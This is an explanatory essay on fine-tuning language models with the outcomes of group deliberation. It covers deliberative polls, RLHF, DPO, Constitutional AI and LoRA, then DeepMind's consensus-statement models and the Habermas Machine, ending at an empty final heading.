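# Fine-Tuning Language Models on the Outcomes of Group Deliberation

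## Deliberated views and the ways to train a model on them

Fine-tuning is further training for a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, and the example answers and ratings they supply determine much of how the assistant behaves. These often come from contractors or the developer's own staff. Since 2022, several research groups have tried using the positions that groups of people reach after discussing a question instead. Their work combines machine learning with deliberative democracy, a school of political thought in which a public decision gets its authority from the exchange of reasons that preceded it.

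Such a project can fail in two ways. The training may barely change the model, or it may succeed in moving the model, but toward a position that nobody deliberated, such as the average of people's unconsidered survey answers. A change in the model is therefore not evidence that its new position came from deliberation.

### What makes a view deliberated

A deliberated view is the position a group holds after its members have learned about a question and discussed it. An ordinary opinion poll adds up the answers of people who were asked separately, most of whom have had little reason to study the question. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, call such opinions "raw" because nobody has had to justify them to anyone else.

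James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, devised the deliberative poll in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the organisers first survey a random, representative sample. They then send its members balanced briefing materials and invite them to spend a weekend together, during which small groups with trained moderators discuss the issue and draw up questions for competing experts and politicians. At the end, everyone answers the original survey again. In Sofia in 2007, the share of participants who wanted the Roma to live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%. But the share who thought that Roma neighbourhoods bred crime and disease rose from 60% to 69%, so views of the Roma did not become more favourable on every question. A model trained on the answers given before the weekend would respond differently from one trained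 on the answers given after it.

Members of a citizens' assembly develop a common set of recommendations, to which they can attach reasons and conditions. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, a study of close to 300 deliberative processes, recommends random selection that matches the community's demographic profile, access to a wide range of evidence, and at least four full days of meetings in person. The recommendations from an assembly can serve as prose training data, whereas a deliberative poll produces numerical data from individual answers to questions that the organisers wrote.

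Revel and Pénigaud have two reservations about deliberative polls. The first is that participants still choose among options that others set in advance. The second is that the result is hypothetical, because it describes what the public would think if it had the chance to consider the matter, and most people have not had that chance. A model that faithfully reproduced a deliberated view might therefore give answers that many of the people it represents would reject today.

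### How much discussion changes

Before-and-after tables can overstate the effect of discussion, because people who take the same survey twice change some of their answers anyway. A deliberative poll that Meta ran with Stanford in October 2023 had a control group to correct for this. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States who spent a weekend deliberating about how AI chatbots should behave, and a control group of 1,108 who only filled in the two surveys.

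One proposal was that chatbots should use a person's past conversations even without informing that person. On a scale from 0 to 10, Brazilian support fell from 5.08 to 4.02, and the share opposed rose from 42.6% to 56.9%. German support fell from 4.14 to 3.23, but about half of that shift also appeared in the control group, whose members had discussed nothing. After subtracting the control group's change, the fall was 1.15 points in Brazil and 0.46 in Germany, and the German fall was too small to distinguish from chance.

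The same subtraction, applied to 36 survey items, leaves statistically significant shifts on 11 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. Chance alone would produce about two per country at the 5% threshold, so the American result is weak evidence of a shift. Another weakness is that only 39% of the people invited took part, and in Brazil the participants already favoured the past-conversations proposal less than the controls did, at 5.08 against 5.75.

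Chang and colleagues point out that an opinion that survives counter-arguments is as much a considered judgment as one that changes. That seems right, but it makes trained models harder to test. When average opinion is nearly the same before and after deliberation, a model that matches the final average may have learned only what an ordinary poll would have supplied. Only questions on which people changed their views can show whether a model has learned deliberated opinion rather than ordinary opinion.

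Averages also miss movement that cancels out. If some supporters of a proposal turn against it while as many opponents come round, the mean stays where it was. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, set out to measure this reshuffling, which they call opinion mixing. Their measure is Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau). Take every possible pair of participants and check whether the one who was more favourable before the event is still the more favourable afterwards. Then

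$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If everybody moves up by two points, no pair changes order and τ is 1. If three people start at 2, 5 and 8 and finish at 6, 2 and 7, the average stays at 5, but one of the three pairs has swapped and τ is 1/3. Lower values mean more reordering. Goyal and colleagues computed τ for every opinion question in the 2023 forum and in a larger one from 2022, which covered 32 countries and dealt with harassment and safety in virtual worlds.

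| | 2022 forum | 2023 forum |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberators / controls | 6,342 / 6,101 | 1,529 / 1,094 |
| Opinion questions | 71 | 44 |
| Median τ, deliberators / controls | 0.248 / 0.296 | 0.327 / 0.385 |
| Questions with more mixing among deliberators | 69 (97%) | 41 (93%) |
| Questions on which variance rose, deliberators / controls | 28 / 2 | 4 / 1 |

For the controls, a τ of 0.296 means that about 35% of pairs swapped places from one survey to the next, with no discussion in between. Among deliberators in the same year, it was about 38%. So most of the reshuffling reflects how loosely people hold their survey answers. Deliberation adds two or three pairs in every hundred, and this increase is very consistent across questions.

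Goyal and colleagues interpret the lower τ as a sign that participants reconsidered their positions. Careless answering after hours of discussion would also lower τ, and two surveys are not enough to distinguish these explanations, though a third survey some months later might help. The controls received no briefing papers, expert panels or group discussion, so it is unknown how much of the effect came from the discussion itself.

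Deliberation does not reliably reduce disagreement either. In the 2022 forum, disagreement (the variance of the answers) rose on 28 of 71 questions among deliberators and on only 2 among controls. A group can end deliberation more sharply divided than it began, and a training method that allows only one answer will lose that division.

A third event, which 38 American colleges and universities joined in 2021, provides some evidence of what changes people's views. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to label 6,232 statements from the discussions of 116 small groups. Groups whose members voiced more support for a proposal moved further toward it, and so did the members who had not spoken on it. The link was stronger when speakers backed their position with examples. Whether an argument was new made no detectable difference. The event had no control group, and the finding is a correlation.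 Still, if justifying a position helps to persuade people, a record of the final votes omits part of what produced them.

### Four things a model can learn from a group

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify the points at which collective input could enter AI development, from the decision whether to build a system, through the choice of data, labels and objectives, to the system's behaviour in use. Fine-tuning is a small part of this process, but developers who talk about training a model on a group's views may have any of four aims.

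A mediator model takes opinions supplied by the members of a group and writes a consensus statement, a short text that most of them should be willing to endorse. DeepMind's first consensus model, from 2022, was of this type. Training improves the model's drafting but does not give it a position on the question. The group's views are supplied in the prompt for each session, and the model does not retain them afterward.

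A group-representing model answers questions as a particular group would, including questions the group never discussed. For such a model, training has to put the group's view into the weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. The natural way to test this is with questions that the developers held out of training.

Developers can also train a model to follow principles that a group has agreed on, as Anthropic did with a public constitution. These principles set out how the assistant should behave, which may differ from how the group itself would answer. A group could be nearly unanimous on capital punishment and still want a chatbot to present both sides, so a model that followed the group's principles would fail a test of whether it answers like the group.

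Finally, a model can learn to produce the answers that a representative panel prefers, such as one chosen by sortition (a lottery with quotas). The panellists judge finished answers, and they do not need to agree on any principle or even meet.

All four kinds of training can be run just as well on first impressions as on deliberated views. But Bachmann and colleagues argue that broad public input typically calls for some deliberation, since most of the people affected are not machine-learning experts.

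### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. Someone writes a prompt and a good answer to it, and training adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more probable, one word or word fragment at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, starting with SFT on about 13,000 prompts for which hired contractors had written answers. SFT doesn't show the model what to avoid, and someone has to write every answer.

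Comparing two answers is often easier than writing one. For the next step, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs and trained a reward model on them, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single score, *r*. For each pair, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

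Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the answer the rater preferred and *y_l* the one the rater rejected. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives an 88% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its SFT version, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data.

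Ouyang and colleagues write that this captures the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". The labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Because the reward model gives each answer a single score, it can reflect a split among raters but not which raters were on each side.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the best possible model for a given reward and a given penalty has a known formula. Turned round, that formula expresses the reward through the model itself. The reward of an answer equals β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. In this expression π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training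 gives to answer *y*, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets how tightly training holds the one to the other. Substituting this into the reward-model loss makes the common term cancel and leaves

$$\text{DPO loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y_w) - h(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over all the pairs in the data, and h(y), short for log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of answer *y*. At the start the model and its copy are identical, both ratios are 1, and the loss on each pair is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the rejected one. The difference inside σ becomes 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), about 0.14, and the loss drops to 0.63. Pairs that the model still puts in the wrong order receive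 more weight in each update. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so a pair carries the information that one is better than the other, and none about whether either is any good.

Constitutional AI replaces much of the human rating with a constitution, a written list of principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this method at Anthropic to make an assistant harmless without any human labels for harmfulness. They gave an assistant trained only to be helpful prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They then instructed it to criticise its answer against a randomly drawn principle and rewrite it, repeating this process four times for each prompt. SFT on the rewritten answers produced a new model.

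That model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate model judged which answer better fit a principle, again chosen at random. The researchers combined 182,831 of these machine judgments with human ratings of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and finished with reinforcement learning.

The researchers say they wrote the 16 principles for each stage "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way" and that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. An assembly that does this should know that each principle governs only about 11,400 of the comparisons, because one of the 16 is drawn at random for each comparison. In the rewriting stage, using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores, so it is unclear how much any single principle contributes.

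Every method so far changes the model's weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, limits how many numbers the training has to learn. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each original weight matrix *W₀* and added a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If *W₀* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* is *d* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *k*, where the rank *r* is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, *B* and *A* hold 65,536 each, so training adjusts 131,072 weights, about 0.8% of the full number. *B* starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is at first identical to the original. Subtracting *BA* later restores the original exactly.

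LoRA makes it practical to keep a separate model for each group because it saves so much storage. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3, a model of 350 gigabytes, take up about 354 gigabytes with LoRA and 35 terabytes without it. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) describes LoRA as the standard approach for fine-tuning large models. A LoRA adapter can hold the results of SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, because LoRA affects how the results of training are stored, not what the model is trained to do.

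### One recommendation in four forms

An invented case makes it easier to see what gets lost on the way from a meeting to a training file. Sixty residents spend four days discussing a chatbot that answers questions about their city's services. By 44 votes to 16 they adopt this recommendation:

> The chatbot should keep a resident's conversations only with their consent, because people who are ill or in debt will not ask for help if they fear that it keeps a file on them. It may keep reports of immediate danger without consent. The city should review this rule after two years.

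Most of the 16 opponents worried about residents who struggle with forms and would have to explain their situation afresh on every visit.

| Form | What goes into the training data | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| SFT example | A resident's question whether the chatbot will remember the conversation, with a model answer: only if you agree, since many people would otherwise hold back about money or health | The vote, the opponents' worry, the review date, and the exception for danger unless another example covers it |
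| Preference pair | The same question with two answers, one that asks for consent (preferred) and one that promises to store everything for better service (rejected) | The reason for the preference, the size of the majority, the exception, the review date |
| Constitutional clause | "Choose the response that keeps personal information only with the user's consent, except in cases of immediate danger." | The reason, the 16 votes against, the review date |
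| Rater's vote | One member's score of 6 out of 7 for the answer that asks for consent | The rule itself, the exception, the review date, and every reason on either side |

The preference pair doesn't identify consent as the difference that matters, because the two answers will also differ in length, tone and vocabulary. A developer would need many pairs, with those other features varied, before training could isolate consent. The clause avoids this problem by stating the point explicitly, and residents can read it and object to it. But its effect depends on how the AI model that does the judging interprets "immediate danger", and most of the four days of discussion may have been about that phrase.

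Of the four records, only the raters' votes can preserve the division of 44 to 16, although they look like the poorest record. To preserve it, the developer must collect a vote from every member and keep the votes separate. A single reward model merges them. A social welfare function also merges them, but it uses an explicit rule to turn the members' individual scores into one score for the group, so people can argue about whether the 16 should have counted for more.

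A score or preference pair in the training file looks the same whether it came from a resident who attended all four days of deliberation or from someone who answered in a few seconds. Evidence that a view was deliberated must come from a separate record of who met, for how long and with what information.

One could also train a mediator model on the assembly's papers, with the sixty members' written opinions as the input and the recommendation they adopted as the target. This would keep the opponents' worry about repeated explanations in the data. But the model would learn from it how to draft a text for a divided group, not what to tell a resident who asks about stored conversations.

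## DeepMind's 2022 model for writing consensus statements

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a mediator model at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to write consensus statements on political questions. They started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. DeepMind's successor to the mediator, the Habermas Machine, has the same basic design.

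### Five minutes to write an opinion

The researchers wrote 152 political questions by hand and used Chinchilla to produce 3,500 more in the same style. They read all of these and removed any that were nonsensical or overly technical, or that seemed likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views. An algorithm sorted the remaining 2,922 questions, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads, into 125 topics. The researchers held out 14 of these topics, with 302 questions, from training, as well as 300 questions on topics that did appear in training.

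The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom through an online platform and put them into 746 groups of four or five. Each group considered four questions. Members had five minutes to write between 10 and 200 words on each question and were told not to look anything up. The model then drafted statements, and every member rated each one from 1 to 7 for both agreement and quality. Members saw every statement twice, and the researchers excluded the ratings of people whose two sets of answers did not match well enough, which removed about a third of the participants.

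Members also rated the question, restated as a claim ("We should lower the speed limit on roads"). Bakker and colleagues call a round divisive if at least one member took the opposite side from the others, which happened in about half of the rounds. In the other half, the group already leaned one way, so common ground was easier to find.

The members wrote their opinions without any briefing or discussion. The model's prompt nevertheless began with a sentence about a citizens' jury, because the researchers thought the reports such juries write after deliberating were a good template for consensus statements.

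### A writer and a predictor of agreement

The researchers first prompted Chinchilla with either instructions alone or instructions and three worked examples. They then fine-tuned it on the statements that participants had rated highly for quality. This is SFT on example answers that the model wrote and people selected. The first round yielded 1,525 such statements. The fine-tuned model then wrote statements for new groups, which added 2,355 highly rated ones, and the researchers trained Chinchilla again on all 3,880. The threshold was a mean quality rating above 5 out of 7 according to the paper's appendix, but 6 or higher according to the main text.

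The researchers did not use agreement ratings to select these examples, because they wanted to keep a range of stances. They therefore fine-tuned the model on well-made statements regardless of which side each one took.

To predict agreement, the researchers trained a reward model, also built on Chinchilla. It takes the question, a statement and one member's opinion, and predicts how strongly that member will agree, so the same statement can score high for one person and low for another. InstructGPT's reward model, by contrast, gave each answer one score for everybody. The researchers trained DeepMind's model on 10,434 pairs of statements that the same person had rated at least two points apart. Some of those statements were generated without the rater's opinion, because the researchers had left out up to two members' opinions without telling the participants. On held-out questions, the reward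 model picked the statement a person preferred more often than six simple rules did, such as choosing the longest statement or the one that shared the most words with the person's opinion.

When a group uses the system, the fine-tuned model writes 16 drafts, with the opinions in a new random order each time. The reward model scores every draft for every member, giving 80 scores for a group of five. A social welfare function then combines each draft's scores into one, and the group sees the draft with the highest combined score. The operator can change the welfare function in this last step, called reranking, without retraining the models. Whether 16 drafts are enough to contain good common ground is still a research question. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) raise it about the successor system in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*.

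### Choosing for the whole group

Bakker and colleagues used a family of welfare functions from economics. If *u₁* to *uₙ* are the members' predicted scores for a statement, its score for the group is

$$W_\alpha(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

The number α sets how heavily the rule penalizes inequality. At α = 0 the formula is the ordinary mean, which economists call utilitarian. At α = 1 the exponent would require dividing by zero, so the rule uses the *n*th root of the product of the scores instead. As α grows without limit, only the lowest score counts. This limit is called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for the arrangement that is best for the worst-off member.

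Suppose the reward model predicts that four members will score statement A at 7, 7, 7 and 1, and statement B at 5 each.

| α | Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mean | 5.50 | 5.00 | A |
| 0.5 | Between mean and product | 4.99 | 5.00 | B |
| 1 | Product (fourth root) | 4.30 | 5.00 | B |
| 2 | Between product and minimum | 2.80 | 5.00 | B |
| ∞ | Minimum | 1.00 | 5.00 | B |

The mean is highest for the statement that leaves three members enthusiastic and one very unhappy. The product and the minimum are both highest for statement B, which everybody moderately likes. As α increases, the choice switches to B just below α = 0.5.

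The formula needs positive numbers, but in a talk with the same title as the paper, Bakker (2023) shows real reward scores on a scale from −10 to 10. Someone has to choose how to shift the scale, and the choice can change the winner. Adding 10 to every score in the example makes A the winner, with a product of 54,043 against 50,625.

Training the reward model does not fix the zero point of each person's scores either. Each training pair compares two statements for the same person, so the model would fit the data equally well if all of one member's scores were three points higher. That shift would not change how statements rank by mean score, because every mean would rise by the same amount, but it could change how they rank by minimum score, because a different member's score could become the lowest. Bakker and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that scores are comparable between people.

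They also tested whether the choice of welfare function mattered to real groups, by having people rate statements selected by the mean, the product and the minimum. Each rule's statements were expected to score best on that rule's own measure, but none did. The only statistically significant difference was the opposite of what was expected, with the least satisfied member rating statements chosen by the mean higher than those chosen by the minimum. The researchers' explanation is that the mean already favors statements that raise the lowest ratings, so the other rules add little. Another possible explanation is that scores are not comparable between members.

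Reranking can also only choose among drafts that the model has written. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, instead use a search that builds a statement piece by piece and keeps the partial versions that best suit the least satisfied member. On a measure of how poorly a statement fits that member, the search averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for picking the best of four finished drafts. However, a prompted language model stood in for each member, so the improvement is only in predicted agreement.

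### How people rated the statements

The main evaluation used new groups and held-out questions. For each group, the researchers averaged the members' agreement with each model's statements and counted which model had the higher average, excluding ties. The full system, with fine-tuning and reranking by the mean, beat the prompted versions of Chinchilla in more than 70% of comparisons. It also beat them when the researchers compared only the least satisfied member's rating.

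Its lead over the fine-tuned model without reranking was much smaller. Bakker and colleagues describe it as similar in size to another of their results, a 59.4% win rate. A regression on the individual ratings estimated the effects of fine-tuning and reranking separately. On familiar topics, fine-tuning raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 49% over prompting with examples, and reranking added about 13%. On unseen topics, the figures were about 42% and 30%.

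The pattern is different for unanimity, which means that every member at least "somewhat agrees" with a statement. The table covers only the divisive rounds.

| Model | Statements less divisive than the original claim | Rounds with a unanimous statement |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, instructions only | 54.6% | 33.8% |
| Prompted, with three examples | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuned, no reranking | 58.8% | 31.9% |
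| Fine-tuned and reranked | 65.6% | 40.8% |

Unanimity increased only when the researchers added reranking to fine-tuning, although the margins of error of the last two rows overlap slightly. This fits the training method, since the researchers used people's judgments of quality to train the model that writes statements, and only the reward model had information about who would object. In about three of every five divisive rounds, the full system still failed to produce a statement that everyone supported.

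In an example from Bakker's talk, two people thought speed limits were mostly fine, though one of them wanted some lower limits reduced further and better enforced. A third wanted lower limits because fast driving pollutes. The consensus statement calls current limits appropriate, asks for stricter enforcement near places such as schools, and proposes educating drivers about fuel efficiency and pollution. It includes the third person's concern about pollution, but uses it to support a policy that this person did not ask for. Whether this is a compromise or a loss for the third person depends on how they rate the statement, so the individual agreement ratings matter more than how balanced the text sounds.

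The researchers also compared the model with people. In groups of four, members rated three model statements alongside the opinions of the other three members, without knowing who had written the opinions. On average, participants preferred the model's statements 78% of the time. They rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65% of the time, and 59.5% of the time on unseen topics. But participants had written their opinions to express their own views rather than to find wording for the whole group. The result therefore shows that members prefer a joint statement to another member's opinion. It does not show how the model would compare with a human mediator given the same task.

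### Leaving some members out

A model could get these ratings by writing pleasant, moderate statements that suit nearly anyone, without using the group's opinions. To test for this, Bakker and colleagues looked at statements that the model had written from only three or four of a group's five opinions. All five members rated these statements without knowing that the model had received only some of their opinions.

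Members whose opinions the model had received gave agreement ratings 0.47 points higher on the seven-point scale than members whose opinions were left out (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their ratings of how well the statements were written were only 0.10 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Together, these results are good evidence that the model uses the particular opinions in its prompt.

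Half a point is a modest effect, though. It probably understates how much the opinions matter, since someone left out may hold the same view as someone included. It also means that members whose opinions were left out can still find the statement fairly agreeable, so a group that sees only the final statement could easily miss the omission.

### A skill of writing for any group

As with any mediator model, the training taught a skill rather than a group's position. The nearly four thousand example statements came from hundreds of groups that disagreed with one another, and the researchers recruited new people for every session. The examples shared the task of finding what several opinions have in common and wording it so that the people who hold them will accept it. The results on unseen topics support this reading, because the full system beat the other models by similar margins on those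 topics. The group's view comes from the prompt, and the model will write as fluently from opinions formed in five minutes as from those of people who have deliberated for four days.

The weights do reflect the taste of the British online workers who gave the ratings in what a good statement sounds like. Bakker and colleagues say they do not know exactly why people preferred the full system's statements, which also received more top marks for quality. They worry that people may use quality as a stand-in for agreement. If so, confident or authoritative writers could gain more influence over the consensus.

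The ratings gathered with the large model also helped train a smaller version with 1.4 billion parameters. It beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla in about 75% of comparisons but lost to the full-size system 59.4% of the time. A small model can thus learn much of the skill if good data already exists. The whole study cost about £46,000.

### Self-Agreement: the same task without people

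Ding and Ito (2023), in *Self-Agreement*, tried to avoid that expense by generating all the data with models. They took 1,000 questions from Yahoo! Answers. For each question, GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, wrote three opinions that conflicted and three that did not, then four candidate agreements for each set. A smaller BERT-type language model turned each opinion and candidate into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured each candidate's similarity to the three opinions in its set. The candidate with the highest total similarity became the training target. Ding and Ito used these examples to train a LoRA adapter for LLaMA, Meta's open 7-billion-parameter model.

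On 100 held-out questions, the adapted model's statements scored 0.86 for similarity when the opinions were compatible and 0.81 when they conflicted, which Ding and Ito describe as comparable to GPT-3's scores. Training on a randomly chosen candidate instead of the best one gave 0.85 and 0.79, so the selection step contributed very little. Ding and Ito used the same similarity measure to select the training data and to test the model, and no human rated a statement at any stage.

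This substitutes similarity between texts for agreement between people, and the two can differ greatly. "We should ban single-use plastics" and "We should not ban single-use plastics" share a subject and nearly every word, yet hardly anyone would endorse both. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025), which uses cosine similarity to study how chatbots help people agree, acknowledges that the measure may miss qualitative aspects of participants' agreement.

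An example from Ding and Ito shows that a statement can score well without resolving a disagreement. Three invented opinions on which country has the best development indicators name India, China and the United States. The adapted model's "agreement" repeats the case for each country and then adds that "we disagree on which country has the top development indicators". Ding and Ito praise its balance, and it is an accurate summary, but it is not a consensus statement because it offers no common answer that all three sides could endorse.

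*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, a 2025 benchmark of deliberation summaries, includes a small judge model trained on 3,600 human assessments. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose language model. Neither figure is high, but training on human assessments more than doubled the correlation.

The invented opinions are a weakness too. Real groups include people with unexpected priorities, but a model prompted for three conflicting views tends to produce the obvious ones. *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of opinion diversity in simulations, found that telling a model to consider diverse perspectives had a negligible effect. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and machine answers to a survey question about data collected by drones. It found that 29.6% of the human answers included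 a request to delete the data, compared with 11.1% of the machine answers. The machine answers covered more themes but were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the human answers. Training a mediator on such material gives it few examples of the objections that make consensus difficult.

Letting the simulated members discuss the question first would not obviously help. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave language-model agents the initial answers of real participants in a logic puzzle and had the agents discuss it. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, the humans reached full agreement 51.1% of the time. The agents did so 85.2% of the time, and 95.6% when they used a reasoning mode. When Shao reworded the puzzle so that the agents could not rely on a familiar answer,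 the reasoning agents still agreed almost every time, and in 74% of all groups they agreed on a wrong answer. A logic puzzle differs from a political question, but agents that give way this easily would be poor substitutes for people when training a mediator.

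## The Habermas Machine

Group members could only rate the statements that DeepMind's 2022 model wrote. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, the Habermas Machine, which also lets them respond to the statements. The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The study involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, 2,473 of whom supplied the training data.

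### One round of mediation

A group of about five people works through one question in roughly 15 minutes:

1. Each member spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. The average opinion is 65 words long.
2. The machine writes several group statements from these opinions.
3. Members rate each statement for agreement and quality and put the statements in order of preference. An election based on these rankings picks a winner.
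4. Each member writes a private critique of the winning statement.
5. The machine writes revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. Members rate and rank these too, and a second election picks a winner.
6. Members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

A session covers three questions. Members also record their own position on all three before the first question and again after the last. They know that an algorithm writes the statements.

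The members never meet or read one another's opinions. Professional mediators call this caucusing, where the mediator talks to each side privately and carries proposals between them. It spares people the pressure of disagreeing face to face, but they learn the others' reasons only through the machine's paraphrase. They receive no briefing, and the machine does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. Unlike a poll, the procedure lets people respond to reasons other than their own, but it leaves out much of what an assembly does.

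### From scores to an election

As in 2022, the machine has two fine-tuned parts. The first is Chinchilla, which the researchers again trained by SFT on statements that participants had rated highly for quality. These statements came from 578 groups discussing 1,630 questions. The second is a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, trained on participants' rankings to predict how much each group member will agree with a statement.

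To produce one statement, the first model writes 16 candidates and the reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The machine then uses these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election. The members themselves vote only on the few statements that win these elections.

The 2022 system had instead fed predicted scores into a welfare function, which required a given score to mean the same thing for everyone. Rankings do not need this assumption. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) add in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that scores may reward people who exaggerate how strongly they feel. However, a ranking does not distinguish a mild preference from a strong one.

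The choice of election rule can change the winner. Suppose two members rank three statements A-B-C, two rank them C-B-A and one ranks them B-C-A. A and C have two first places each, and B has only one. A runoff that eliminates the statement with the fewest first places would remove B, after which C would beat A by three votes to two. The head-to-head contests give a different answer:

| Contest | Votes for the first | Votes for the second |
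|---|---|---|
| B against A | 3 | 2 |
| B against C | 3 | 2 |
| C against A | 3 | 2 |

B beats both alternatives. Everyone ranks it first or second, which makes it a good candidate for common ground, but the runoff would eliminate it first.

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which elects the statement that wins all its head-to-head contests whenever one exists. There is none if, in a group of nine, four members rank the statements A-B-C, three rank them B-C-A and two rank them C-A-B. A then beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. In such cases the Schulze method compares chains of victories, each only as strong as its narrowest win. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 5, so A finishes above C. A's direct win over B has a strength of 6, while the chain from B through C to A has a strength of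 5, so A also finishes above B and is elected.

The Schulze method also prevents similar candidates from splitting the vote. This matters when one model writes all the candidates, since many of them will be nearly identical. Suppose three of five members favour a compromise, which the model has written in three slightly different versions, and two favour a hard-line statement. If each supporter of the compromise prefers a different version, the hard-line statement has the most first-place rankings, with two. But under the Schulze method it loses to every version of the compromise by three votes to two.

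But the rule does not guarantee consensus. If the same three members prefer a statement to every alternative, it wins no matter how much the other two dislike it.

### Against human mediators

In 2022, the researchers had compared their model's statements with opinions that people wrote for themselves. This time they had people act as mediators. They recruited 439 participants for 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group to write statements for the other five. These mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. There was no critique stage, and the group simply compared the human's statement with the machine's.

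Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also agreed with it more strongly and rated its quality higher. The machine's statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the humans'. Length affected the ratings, but the machine's advantage in agreement remained after the researchers adjusted for it. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

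The machine's 56 to 44 lead over briefly trained amateurs is modest, and it does not show how the machine would do against a professional mediator. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, since the machine takes seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

The main experiments involved 1,692 people in 349 groups, who completed 1,047 rounds with critiques. Across three cohorts, members chose the revised statement over the first winner between 64% and 68% of the time. People may prefer a text they have spent time on, so the researchers ran a further test with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques and then ranked new statements, some of which the machine had written with the critiques and some without. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, so the content of the critiques mattered, not only the effort of writing them.

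### Movement toward agreement

To see whether people's own positions changed, the researchers calculated a group agreement index, which is the gap between the percentages of members on each side of the question. A group split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. Across the three main cohorts, the index rose by about eight points on average. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

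When one member of a five-person group changes sides, the index moves by 40 points, so an average gain of eight points equals about one net switch toward the majority every five rounds. This fits participants' own reports that their view had not changed in 60.3% of cases and had moved closer to the group's in 30.1%.

Reading other people's opinions might have had the same effect without any mediator, so the researchers had 372 people in 75 groups rate one another's opinions instead of group statements. Agreement in these groups did not change. This is evidence against that explanation, but the comparison groups also skipped the critique stage, so they wrote and thought less about each question. They also did not talk to one another, so the result does not show that the machine brings people together better than a conversation would.

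The effect may not depend on a machine either. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's. They suggest that caucus mediation itself may be responsible.

### Whose views the statements carry

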